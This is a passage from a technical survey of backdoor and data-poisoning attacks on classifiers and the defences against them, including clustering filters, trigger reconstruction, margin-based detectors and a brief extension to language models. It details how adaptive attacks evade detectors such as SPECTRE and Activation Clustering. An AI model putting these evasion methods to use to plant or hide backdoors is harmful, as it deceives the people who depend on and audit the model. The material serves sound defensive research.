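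The theory is also of little use at a poison rate of 0.01%, because its bound on errors for triggered inputs includes the poisoned model's overall risk divided by the poison rate, which multiplies that risk by 10,000. Wang and colleagues leave vanishingly small poison rates as an open problem and conjecture that the answer depends on both the data and the learning algorithm.

Research on malware classifiers provides evidence that a small share of poisoned data can shift a classifier. In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) attacked models that classify programs by features such as the number of sections in a file. Many of these features can take a huge range of values, most of which almost never occur. The attack adds a trigger made of rare values to benign programs and leaves their labels unchanged. At test time, malware with the same values should pass as benign.

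Tian and colleagues compared poisoning the benign programs most similar to malware with poisoning those that a model found least typical of benign software. They also compared several kinds of trigger. One used features with a strong influence on the model, set to their rarest values. Another used features whose values are heavily concentrated in one range, set to a value from the emptiest range. The table shows the share of malware with four-feature triggers that neural networks still detected, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

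| Programs poisoned | Trigger | Windows, 30 poisons | Android, 100 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to malware | Influential features | 85.2% | 93.2% |
| Similar to malware | Sparse features | 0.8% | 42.8% |
| Least typical | Influential features | 48.7% | 89.3% |
| Least typical | Sparse features | 0.2% | 7.5% |

On the Windows data, sparse features made a much larger difference than the choice of programs. On Android, the attack needed both sparse features and the right programs to work well. The comparison does not isolate the effect of nearness to the decision boundary, because benign programs that resemble malware and those that look least benign may both lie near it.

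With 16 trigger features, a single poisoned program among about 600,000 reduced detection on the Windows data to 0%. Adding more poisoned programs sometimes weakened the attack when those programs were typical of benign software. This is hard to reconcile with Proposition 1, in which each additional poison strengthens the attack on average.

Tian and colleagues also reduced the sparsity directly by replacing extreme values in the Windows data with less extreme ones and merging thinly populated ranges with their neighbours. Small numbers of poisoned samples then no longer produced a backdoor, and accuracy on clean data remained at 99.2%. The improvement on the Android data was modest. A later study, *Density Boosts Everything*, combined compression with a training method that fills sparse regions, and also made malware detectors more resilient to attacks.

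These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, but removing extreme values also shrinks the trigger, so the Windows result may partly reflect the smaller size. Sparsity alone isn't enough, since sparse triggers did no better than the others when Tian and colleagues transferred the attack to LightGBM, which classifies programs with decision trees. Malware features are also fixed measurements of a file, whereas an image network learns its features during training and may fill or empty a region as it learns.

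### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The boundary and density explanations predict the same result for a trigger that moves images into an empty region between classes. To tell them apart, researchers would need to vary the two properties separately:

| Where the trigger moves images | Boundary explanation | Density explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near a boundary, few clean examples | Strong attack | Strong attack |
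| Near a boundary, many clean examples | Strong attack | Weak attack |
| Far from any boundary, few clean examples | Weak attack | Strong attack |
| Far from any boundary, many clean examples | Weak attack | Weak attack |

Researchers could measure a point's position by its margin in an unpoisoned model, and density by the distance to the nearest clean feature vectors. The triggers should be equally visible, move features equally far and cluster them equally tightly, because a difference in any of these might explain the result. A dense region near the boundary is the hardest condition to create, but researchers could add correctly labelled clean images there, much as density boosting fills sparse regions.

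Researchers could also keep the number of poisons at five while increasing the training set from 5,000 to 500,000 images. If the influence formula is right, each poison should move the scores a hundred times less in the largest set than in the smallest. If the network instead behaves like Manoj and Blum's learner, the attack should remain about as strong. To test the role of capacity, the researchers could keep the data and trigger fixed and vary the network's width. They would need to repeat each condition with different random seeds and different poisoned images.

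## Detection by clustering features, and poison that avoids forming a cluster

Some filters rely on latent separability, meaning that the poisoned examples in the target class form a separate cluster. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found this separation in all six earlier attacks they tested, including BadNets and Blend. They then designed two attacks that largely avoid the separation and require only poisoning the training data. These attacks also involve a complicated boundary, but it runs among the triggered inputs and does not depend on the ambiguous region between classes.

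### Why poisoned examples form clusters

Qi and colleagues discuss two possible causes. The first, which Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) had proposed in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, is that the trigger has to outweigh the image's other features. A triggered dog labelled "cat" still looks like a dog, so the network learns a strong trigger signal, which only the poisoned examples contain. The second is that the network may learn "trigger means cat" as a shortcut, unrelated to recognising cats, and then nothing in training pushes triggered dogs and real cats towards similar features.

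The two causes can operate together, but they differ in how much of the original image should remain in the features. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Bryant Chen (not the Chen who designed Blend), Carvalho and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with triggered 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisoned feature vectors lay close to those of clean 4s, 5s and 6s, so the features still reflected the original digits, not only the trigger. This evidence comes from just one plot of a simple dataset.

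### Spectral Signatures step by step

Tran and colleagues' method, Spectral Signatures, has five steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data and compute a feature vector zᵢ for each training example.
2. In each class, subtract the mean vector z̄ from every example's vector.
3. Find the direction v, of length one, in which the centred vectors vary most.
4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((zᵢ − z̄) · v)².
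5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch. The number removed from each class is 1.5 times the defender's upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.

Suppose a class has eight clean examples, one each at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), and two at (0, 0). An attacker adds two poisoned examples at (0, 5), which moves the mean to (0, 1). After centring, the squared horizontal coordinates sum to 12 and the squared vertical ones to 44, so v is vertical. Each poisoned example scores 16, and no clean one scores more than 4. If the defender's limit is two, the filter removes three examples: both poisoned ones and one clean one.

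If the poisoned examples are at (0, 2) instead, they still lie above every clean example. But the vertical total is now only 10.4, so v is horizontal and both poisoned examples score 0. The filter removes three examples, all of them clean.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups reliably if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/q

The two μs are the groups' mean feature vectors, q is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. The means must be about 7.7σ apart when q is 10% and about 77σ apart when q is 0.1%.

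The condition is stricter than necessary, and the first version of the example does not meet it. But poison is harder to find when there is less of it. The proof shows that poison adds a variance of q(1 − q)‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² along the line between the means. Five images in a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 add a variance of σ² only if the means are about 32σ apart. So five poisoned images may escape this filter because they are so few, even if they lie well away from the clean examples.

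Tran and colleagues tested much larger amounts of poison, adding 250 or 500 images with small triggers to a CIFAR-10 class. Their filter used features from a layer near the end of a ResNet. In their main results, it missed at most 7 of 500 poisoned images and at most 57 of 250. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate on an unpoisoned network. The method failed when they applied it directly to pixels, which supports their claim that the network amplifies the trigger.

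However, a large share of poison does not guarantee detection. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tests Spectral Signatures against its own attack, in which the poisoned images have features similar to those of the target class. With 100 poisoned images among 800, Spectral Signatures flagged 135 images, but in most pairs of classes none of the flagged images were poisoned.

### What Activation Clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE add

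Activation Clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, divides each class into two groups instead of ranking its examples. It reduces the feature vectors to ten dimensions and applies k-means, which chooses the groups so that examples lie close to their own group's mean. K-means always produces two groups, so the defender must decide whether one of them is poison. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without one group and then classify that group with the new network. If the new network gives most of the group's images a different label, they are probably poisoned. A faster test compares the groups' sizes. Clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while digit classes with 15% poison split 85 to 15.

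With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the method sorted more than 99.9% of the examples correctly, while clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly. Chen and colleagues could not test the method on their traffic-sign network with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, because that was too little to plant a backdoor. When there is very little poison, splitting the clean examples in half gives k-means a lower error than separating out the poisoned ones. If the clean examples are normally distributed, five poisoned images among 5,000 would have to lie about 25 standard deviations from the clean mean for k-means to separate them. Guo and colleagues add that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, can also leave the two groups poorly separated.

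*Demon in the Variant* (2019) introduced SCAn, which uses information from all the classes. It models feature vectors as normally distributed, estimates how they vary within classes, and compares how well one group and two groups fit each class. It needs a small set of clean data, which can be about 1% of the size of the training set.

SPECTRE, by Hayase and colleagues (2021), addresses the failure in the second version of the example, where the clean examples varied so much horizontally that they hid the poison. It first rescales the features so that clean examples vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. The clean variances are 1.5 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. Dividing the squared coordinates by these variances changes the horizontal total from 12 to 8 and the vertical total from 10.4 to 20.8, so v becomes vertical again. The poisoned examples now score 5.12 and the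 clean ones at most 3.92.

But the defender does not know which examples are clean. If she calculates the variances from all ten, both totals become 10, so neither direction stands out. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the covariance, which limits the influence of outliers. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a construction in which filtering without this step fails to reduce the share of poison.

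SPECTRE also replaces the single direction v with the quantum entropy score from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019):

τᵢ = (zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ U (zᵢ − z̄)

The matrix U weights several high-variance directions, so the filter can find poison spread across more than one of them.

### Triggered images that keep their correct labels

Qi and colleagues add the trigger to images from every class but relabel only some of them as the target class. The others, which they call regularisation samples, keep their correct labels. Suppose the target class is "aeroplane" and the training set contains two triggered birds, one labelled "aeroplane" and the other "bird". A network that learned to answer "aeroplane" whenever it detected the trigger, regardless of the bird's features, would misclassify the second image. To fit both labels, the network must combine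 the trigger with other features of each image.

The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses weaker triggers in training than at test time, so the test-time signal is stronger than any the network learned to ignore. The training triggers also vary, so the poisoned images have less in common. In Adaptive-Blend, each triggered training image contains a random half of the pieces of a faint picture, and the test images contain the whole picture. In Adaptive-Patch, each triggered training image contains one of four partly transparent patches, and each test image contains two opaque ones.

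The main experiments used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 150 relabelled images in each attack. Adaptive-Blend added 150 regularisation samples and Adaptive-Patch added 300. Qi and colleagues averaged three runs and gave each defence the better of its results with and without data augmentation. The table shows the percentage of relabelled images that each defence removed:

| Attack | Success rate without defence | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
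|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Blend | 89.0 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After SPECTRE and retraining, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 69.0% of the time and Adaptive-Patch 94.8%, compared with 5.7% for Blend and 0.8% for BadNets. SPECTRE gives a more informative comparison than Activation Clustering and SCAn, which detected none of the Adaptive-Blend images but also none of the ordinary Blend images.

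Further tests help separate the effects of the two techniques. SPECTRE removed 96.4% of the poisoned images in the Blend attack, 67.3% when the training triggers were weaker and varied, and 6.9% when the attacker also added regularisation samples. Using less poison was not enough to evade SPECTRE, which still removed 84.0% of the poisoned images when Blend used only 50. When Qi and colleagues tested Adaptive-Patch's patches without regularisation samples, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poisoned images.

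These attacks need a moderate amount of poison. They became much easier to detect with 1,000 relabelled images, and Adaptive-Blend succeeded only 18.1% of the time with 50. The results also depend on the network and dataset. With a VGG-16 network, Spectral Signatures removed more than half of the relabelled images in both attacks. On German traffic signs, SPECTRE removed none of the Adaptive-Blend images, but it removed none of the ordinary Blend images either.

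Qi et al.'s figures also cast doubt on part of the boundary-sampling comparison. He et al. report ten success rates for the two adaptive attacks with randomly selected images. Eight match figures from Qi et al. to a tenth of a point, although the two groups describe different networks and different numbers of poisoned images. Two of the matching figures, 0.7% and 21.3%, are the shares of poisoned images that STRIP removed in Qi et al.'s tests, but He et al. present them as attack success rates after STRIP. If He et al. copied these figures, the gains they report for boundary selection in those two cases come from comparing different quantities.

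### A boundary among the triggered inputs

Whereas Eminence is meant to gather triggered inputs in one place between classes, Qi and colleagues try to scatter them. They vary the triggers and give similar triggered images different labels, so the network has to separate triggered inputs from one another. The attacker chooses at random which images to relabel, so no simple rule predicts the labels. The resulting boundary is complicated in input space but flat in feature space, because the head is linear. The feature extractor therefore has to move some triggered birds across the boundary and leave others where they are.

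Their method does not use margins, class prototypes or a surrogate model, and they do not measure how close the poisoned images lie to the classifier's decision boundary. They instead plot distances to the flat surface in feature space that best separates poisoned from clean examples, which they found with a support vector machine using the true poison labels. A defender does not have those labels and could not find the surface this way. The plots show that adaptive poison lies much closer to the clean examples than ordinary poison does, although some separation remains.

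A tight cluster helps Eminence work with very few images, but it would make the attack easier to detect if the attacker used many. Adaptive-Blend avoids a tight cluster but gives the network a harder pattern to learn, which may be why 50 relabelled images were not enough.

### Attackers who control training

An attacker who trains the model can penalise unusual features directly. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DEFEAT*, start with a clean network and optimise a faint pattern that pushes images towards the target class. They also train small classifiers on the outputs of the network's intermediate layers and then keep these classifiers fixed. Finally, they fine-tune the network on clean and triggered images with an additional loss:

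L = mean Σₗ λₗ |hₗ(zₗ(x)) − hₗ(zₗ(t(x)))|

Here zₗ(x) is the output of layer l for a clean image x, t(x) is the same image with the trigger, hₗ is the small classifier for that layer, and λₗ is the layer's weight. The loss is low when the trigger barely changes the small classifiers' outputs. The attacker alternates between improving the pattern and fine-tuning the network.

This loss does not directly remove latent separability. It makes the features of a triggered dog resemble those of the same dog without the trigger, but a clustering filter compares the triggered dog with clean examples of the target class. If the target is "cat", a triggered dog with dog-like features could still stand out among the cats. The features also cannot match completely at the final layer, because the linear head would then give both images the same label.

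Zhao and colleagues did not test any clustering filter, which is consistent with their threat model, where the customer receives only the finished network. They used a default poison rate of 10% and tested four other defences. One was neural attention distillation, which repairs a network by fine-tuning it on clean data under the guidance of a second network. After 20 passes, DEFEAT still succeeded 80.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for BadNets. This is evidence that DEFEAT resists repair, but it does not show that the features of poisoned and clean inputs are inseparable.

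*Marksman Backdoor* (2022), which describes an attack that can send inputs to any class, provides a more direct test. It compared the Spectral Signatures scores of 5,000 clean and 500 triggered samples and found no clear separation. Qi and colleagues say that earlier attackers who controlled training had made clean and triggered samples indistinguishable, and leave open whether an attacker can do this by poisoning the data alone.

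### A trigger as an ordinary feature

All these filters assume that poison differs from natural variation. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the data alone cannot justify this assumption. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on these photographs were more likely to classify another image as a cat if it contained a hat. But the same dataset could have come from photographers who liked to photograph cats in hats. A filter that receives only the dataset must treat both cases alike, so it cannot detect the attack in one without raising a false alarm in the other.

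Some triggers occur without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the image "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for such triggers and found that Activation Clustering could not distinguish sets containing triggered images from clean sets.

Khaddaj and colleagues base their own assumption on the attack's effect. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a red square". Let g(k) be the average margin of the assigned label on held-out examples with that feature, when the training set contains k other examples with it. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

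s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The defense assumes that if the attacker poisons p images, the trigger is stronger than every other feature that also occurs in p training images. It measures strength at k = αp, where α is the share of the data used to train each network, usually one half.

To estimate the strengths, they trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set. They then approximated each example's margin as a sum of contributions from the images in the training subset, and searched for groups of images that raised one another's margins most. In eight experiments, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of images, or 20% in one case, and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images, which had ranged from 10.7% to 75.6%, rose to between 83.1% and 85.1%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

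The assumption initially failed in one experiment with a 5% poison rate. Half of the poisoned images were enough to plant the backdoor fully, so adding one more had almost no effect, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem.

### Does a five-image attack satisfy the assumption?

Khaddaj and colleagues tested poison rates of 1.5% to 10%, or at least 750 images, so their experiments do not cover an attack like Eminence, which uses far fewer. Its trigger would have a very strong average effect per poisoned image. Suppose the poison raises the target class's margin on triggered inputs from −5 to 5. The average increase per poisoned image is then about 0.013 with 750 images and 2 with five.

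But the assumption concerns strength at a particular number of poisoned images. With five poisoned images and networks trained on half of the data, that number is two or three. If one image is enough to plant the backdoor, the margin will already have levelled off and the measured strength will be close to zero, as in the failed experiment. Smaller subsets might help, but the proof requires them to contain at least one poisoned image on average, so each must include at least 20% of the data.

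Natural features are also more likely to have effects as large as the trigger's when p is five. Among natural features shared by 750 images, few have a large effect each time the network trains on one more image. Five nearly identical photographs of an unusual lorry might have a large effect, because each helps the network classify the others. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly contrast a rare dog breed, for which one more image helps a lot, with a common feature such as grass. Eminence's trigger would need a larger effect than every such group of five.

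The assumption also requires the backdoor to come from the poison. If Eminence's optimised pattern already pushes images towards the target class in an unpoisoned network, the five poisoned images add less, and the trigger's measured strength falls. Researchers could check this by training networks with zero to five poisoned images and plotting the target class's margin on triggered inputs. A sharp rise after the first image, followed by a plateau, would mean the attack works but violates the assumption at the point where Khaddaj and colleagues would normally measure it.

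## Defences that measure distance to the decision boundary

Someone who downloads a trained classifier has no training data to filter but can still measure where its decision boundaries lie. A backdoor puts almost every input close to the target class, so an unusually small change may be enough to move an input into it. Inputs already assigned to that class may have unusually large margins or labels that are hard to change. These are properties of the victim model, which may classify triggered inputs confidently even if the poisoned images were ambiguous for the attacker's surrogate.

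### Neural Cleanse: the smallest change that reaches a class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) measures the distance to a class as the size of the smallest patch that moves images from all the other classes into it. In a backdoored model, the trigger is already such a patch, so the distance to the target class can't exceed the trigger's size. The other classes have no trigger, so moving images into them generally takes a larger patch.

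For each class t, the defender takes a set of clean images x and searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ that minimise

ℓ(f((1 − m)x + mΔ), t) + λ‖m‖₁

Here f is the model and ℓ is its classification loss. Each entry of the mask lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of its pixel the pattern replaces. The sum of the entries, ‖m‖₁, is the size of the patch in pixels. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight λ during the search so that the patch moved more than 99% of the images into class t.

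The defender then looks for a class with an unusually small patch. If the patch sizes for ten classes are 16, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 75 pixels, their median is 61. The distances from the median are 45, 9, 6, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 9 and 14, and the median of those distances is 5.5. Multiplying 5.5 by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, gives 8.15. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 8.15. Neural Cleanse flags any class with a small patch and an index above 2, so it flags the first class, whose index is 5.5. If the first patch had covered 45 pixels instead of 16, the index would have been just under 2 and Neural Cleanse would not have flagged the class, although its patch would still have been the smallest.

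In the original tests, six backdoored models that classified digits, traffic signs or faces all had an index above 3, while the clean versions had an index below 2. In one face model with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. Four of the six attacks were BadNets attacks with 10% to 20% poisoned examples, so the results provide little evidence about attacks with very low poison rates.

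Large triggers are harder to find. On 32 × 32 traffic sign images, the method stopped flagging the target class when a square trigger grew beyond 14 × 14, or 196 pixels. In the notation above, Eminence's mask equals the blending weight α at every pixel, so on an image of the same size it adds up to 1,024α pixels, or 205 at a weight of 0.2, slightly more than 196. This is only an upper bound on the size of the target class's patch, so the search might still find a smaller one. In two of the face models, the reconstructed patch was less than a fifth the size of the original trigger and activated the same backdoor.

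Boundary sampling leaves the trigger's size unchanged, but it may still weaken the guarantee, because in tests by He and colleagues, BadNets with boundary sampling fell short of the 99% success rate that the search requires. The original trigger would then not qualify, so the search would have to find a stronger or larger one.

### Classes that are naturally close

A small patch can also exist without an attacker when a class has a simple, easily copied feature. If the smallest patch in the worked example covered 40 pixels for this reason, its anomaly index would be 2.6 and Neural Cleanse would raise a false alarm.

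*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) calls such patches natural triggers. In one example, a 25 × 25 patch resembling the eyes and beak of a junco made a clean ImageNet classifier label 78% of hummingbird photographs "junco". The paper also studies models from TrojAI, a US government competition to tell backdoored models from clean ones. One clean model had two classes of traffic sign, both blue octagons, that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A scanner called ABS, which also reconstructs triggers, found a patch resembling that symbol and reported a backdoor.

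In that round of the competition, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from injected ones. Allowing larger patches made the problem worse. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, ABS wrongly flagged more than 400 of the clean models. A defender who raises the limit to find a trigger spread over the whole image may therefore be unable to recognise a clean model.

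EX-RAY checks whether a reconstructed trigger consists of the features that already separate the victim class from the target class. It finds the smallest group of neurons in a late layer whose values can swap the labels. Copying these values from the target class's images to the victim class's images must produce the target label, and copying them the other way must produce the victim label. EX-RAY then repeats the search using victim images with and without the trigger. If the two groups of neurons largely overlap, the trigger is probably natural.

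Simply comparing feature vectors would not have been enough to tell a backdoor from a natural trigger. The natural trigger should have brought the average features of triggered images closer to those of the target class than the backdoor did, but the distance was 0.74 in a clean model with a natural trigger and 0.59 in one backdoored model.

When Liu and colleagues added EX-RAY to ABS, it removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%. Those misses are a concern for attacks such as Narcissus, which deliberately strengthens the target class's own features, so EX-RAY might classify its trigger as natural. A yellow square on boundary samples should be easier to recognise, because it isn't among the features that separate stop signs from speed-limit signs. EX-RAY's effect on Eminence is harder to predict, because Eminence's pattern moves images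 from many classes to one place, and the features it changes may not match those that separate any single pair of classes.

Class-distance hardening, which Tao and colleagues proposed in 2022, changes the model instead of checking the trigger. The defender generates patterns that move images from one class to another, adds them to training images and trains the model to classify those images correctly. This increases the distance between classes, so natural shortcuts become longer and an injected one should stand out more. The training may also remove the injected shortcut if one of the generated patterns resembles the trigger.

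Hardening is particularly relevant to ambiguous-region attacks because it adds correctly labelled examples near the boundaries. If an attack works because clean examples are lacking there, hardening a model before it trains on poisoned data should weaken the attack. The benefit is less certain once the backdoor is in place, since the generated patterns may move images across a different part of the boundary.

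### FeatureRE: a shared pattern among the features

Searching for a fixed patch is poorly suited to finding triggers that warp an image or change its style, so Wang, Mei and colleagues moved part of the search into feature space in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. They plotted the features of ResNet-18 networks with six kinds of backdoor and found that most triggered inputs had similar values on a small group of neurons, regardless of what the image showed.

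Their method, FeatureRE, describes this group with a mask m and the shared values with a pattern t. The feature vectors a that fit the pattern form the set

{a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t}

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. They call this set a hyperplane, although it loses one dimension for every neuron in the mask. If the mask selects 15 of 512 features, for example, the set has 497 dimensions.

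The defender trains a small network to act as the trigger while optimising the mask. The triggered images must stay close to the originals, their values on the selected neurons must vary little, and the mask must be small. If the resulting feature pattern moves more than 80% of the images into the class under examination, FeatureRE reports a backdoor. This threshold is fixed and, unlike Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE doesn't need to compare the class with the others.

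FeatureRE had an average detection accuracy of 93%. Against WaNet, the image-warping attack, it identified nine of ten backdoored digit models and eight of ten backdoored traffic-sign models. It wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. ABS identified seven of the backdoored digit models and five of the traffic-sign ones.

Eminence gives triggered inputs similar features, which helps it succeed with very few poisoned images but could also make it easier for FeatureRE to find. If these inputs have nearly the same feature vector in the victim model, they vary little on every neuron, whether their cluster lies between classes or inside one. However, a pattern might also gather features this way in an unpoisoned model. If that model happens to give the cluster one label, FeatureRE could report a backdoor that nobody planted.

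### MM-BD: the largest margin in each class

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, measured how far inside a class an input can get. For each class c, the defender searches for the input with the largest margin:

r_c = max over x of [s_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of s_k(x)]

The search starts from 30 images of random noise and repeatedly adjusts their pixels to increase the margin. It does not need clean images or an assumption about how the attacker adds the trigger. The reasoning is that the same trigger pattern appears in many training images, while ordinary photographs of a class vary. The network overfits to the pattern, which raises the target class's score and lowers the other classes' scores.

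A linear model without bias terms makes the argument more precise. Suppose class c has the score w_c · x and training gives every example a margin of at least τ. A clean image x from class s then satisfies

(w_s − w_t) · x ≥ τ

where t is the target class. The attacker adds a pattern v to the image and relabels it, so the trained model must also satisfy

(w_t − w_s) · (x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two inequalities gives (w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ. The trigger alone therefore gives the target class a lead over the source class of at least twice the margin guaranteed for ordinary examples. But this result sets no upper limit on the margins of other classes, so it doesn't prove that the target class has the largest margin.

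The calculation also suggests how boundary sampling could make the backdoor less visible. If the source class leads the target class by only q on the clean image in the trained model, the trigger must contribute at least τ + q. For a boundary sample, q is close to zero, so the guaranteed contribution falls from 2τ to about τ. The attacker can't reduce the trigger's contribution much further if the trigger is to work on typical images. To flip a test image on which the source class leads by 8, for example, the trigger must contribute more than 8, whichever images the attacker poisoned.

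To decide whether the largest margin r is suspicious, the defender fits a gamma distribution to the margins of the other K − 1 classes and calculates

p = 1 − H(r)^(K − 1)

where H(r) is the share of the fitted distribution below r. This is the probability that the largest of K − 1 draws would exceed r. MM-BD reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. With ten classes, r has to exceed about 99.4% of a distribution that the defender estimated from only nine numbers.

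On CIFAR-10, MM-BD identified between 77% and 100% of backdoored models, depending on the trigger and on whether it affected one class or all of them. It wrongly reported a backdoor in 13% of clean models. Each test took 27 seconds on average, compared with 308 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

The results for a clean-label attack show how detection depends on the strength of the backdoor:

| Poison rate | Attack success rate | Backdoored models detected |
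|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11.3% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65.1% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88.3% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94.1% | 10 of 10 |

The weak attacks were harder to detect but also less useful to the attacker. Eminence would be a more demanding test because it combines a very low poison rate with a high success rate. MM-BD detected a different attack with a poison rate of 0.16% and a success rate of 81.5%, but Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested this on only one model.

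### Suppressing a class's ordinary features

Comparing margins between classes fails when one class is naturally distinctive. In a clean model, that class may have an unusually large margin and cause a false alarm. In a backdoored model, it can hide the backdoor's target class by having an equally large margin. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) tried to solve both problems by penalising each class's ordinary features during the search. The margin that remains should come mostly from a trigger.

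Suppose a linear classifier has a clean class with weight vector (5, 0, 0), whose examples all lie along the first axis. The target class has weight vector (0, 3, 2). Its examples lie along the second axis and contribute the 3, while the trigger contributes the 2. If the defender searches for the input of length one with the highest score for each class, the clean class reaches 5 and the target class only √13, or about 3.6. If she allows only inputs at right angles to each class's own examples, the clean class drops to 0 and the target class to 2, so the target class now stands out.

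Yang and colleagues prove this for any linear model in which a clean class's weight vector is a sum of its own examples with non-negative coefficients. They cite multi-class support vector machines and perceptrons as examples. But the usual versions of both also subtract examples of rival classes, which would leave the clean classes with scores above zero. If a class has many varied examples, they might also span the whole feature space, and then no input would be at right angles to all of them.

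In a real network, the defender uses a penalty instead of a strict rule. For each class, she takes ten clean images and learns a mask that keeps the features the model needs to recognise the class. For MM-BD, she then searches for an input z that minimises

−[s_t(z) − max over k ≠ t of s_k(z)] + λC_t(z)

The first part is the negative of the margin. C_t(z) is the average cosine similarity between the features of z and the masked features of the clean images, with negative values counted as zero. The same penalty can be added to Neural Cleanse.

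The method was tested at the lowest poison rates that still gave high attack success rates. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions on CIFAR-10. A decision on a backdoored model counted as correct only if it included the right target class.

| Model | Poison rate | MM-BD | MM-BD with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 86 | 96 |
| BadNets, all source classes | 0.1% | 82 | 92 |
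| Label-consistent attack | 5% | 30 | 76 |
| BadNets, one source class | 0.1% | 66 | 96 |
| BadNets, one source class, mixed labels | 0.1% + 0.1% | 40 | 70 |
| WaNet, one source class | 5% | 0 | 20 |

In the mixed-label attack, some triggered images keep their correct labels, like the regularisation samples of Qi and colleagues. Keeping these labels made most attacks harder to detect. The penalty improved detection in nearly every case, but lowered it from 90% to 88% for WaNet with all source classes. Each percentage comes from ten models tested five times each, so the 50 trials are not independent.

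For Neural Cleanse, the penalty raised detection of BadNets with all source classes from 90% to 100%. It did not reduce false alarms, which occurred in 28% of trials on clean models without the penalty and 30% with it. With the penalty, MM-BD had a false-alarm rate of 4% on CIFAR-10, but 14% on traffic signs and 12% on a 40-class subset of Tiny ImageNet.

An attacker who knows about the penalty could build the trigger from the target class's own features. Yang and colleagues tested this with "dog" as the target class and pieces of a dog's face as the trigger. At a blending weight of 0.8, the triggered images had a similarity of 0.64 to the dog class's ordinary features, almost as high as the 0.67 between clean dog images. The method still detected the attack in 90% of trials at this weight, and in 100% at weights up to 0.5.

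A cluster between several classes would probably receive a smaller penalty. If ten class prototypes had equal lengths and were at right angles to one another, the point midway between all of them would have a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with each. The penalty would therefore do relatively little to stop the search from reaching Eminence's cluster. Whether the detector then flagged the model would depend on how large a margin the victim had learned there. The lowest poison rate in the main tests was 0.1%, ten times Eminence's rate.

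*CSO-LLM* (2026) extends this approach to language models. It searches through discrete pieces of text and averages the largest margins it finds for each class. If the model has enough classes, *CSO-LLM* uses the same kind of p-value as MM-BD. Two or three classes give too few margins to estimate a distribution, so in that case it compares the largest average with a fixed threshold.

### Predictions that are too stable

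Other defences test each input as it arrives by perturbing the input or the model and checking whether the predicted label changes. They assume that a trigger makes the label harder to change than ordinary features do.

STRIP (2019) overlays the incoming image with clean images and measures the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low if the predictions barely vary. SCALE-UP (2023) multiplies the pixel values by several factors, caps them at the maximum brightness, and counts how often the label stays the same. IBD-PSC (2024) leaves the image unchanged and scales the parameters of the network's batch-normalisation layers, which adjust the size of the signals between layers. It then measures the model's average confidence in the original label.

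These methods can catch a triggered input that the victim model classifies with great confidence, because an excessive margin keeps the label stable when the input is mixed with other images. Suppose that mixing two images equally averages the model's scores for them. The model gives "dog" a margin of 4 over "cat" on a clean photograph, which means 98% confidence if other classes are negligible. The defender mixes it with a photograph in which "cat" leads "dog" by 6. The margin becomes (4 − 6)/2 = −1, and the label changes to "cat".

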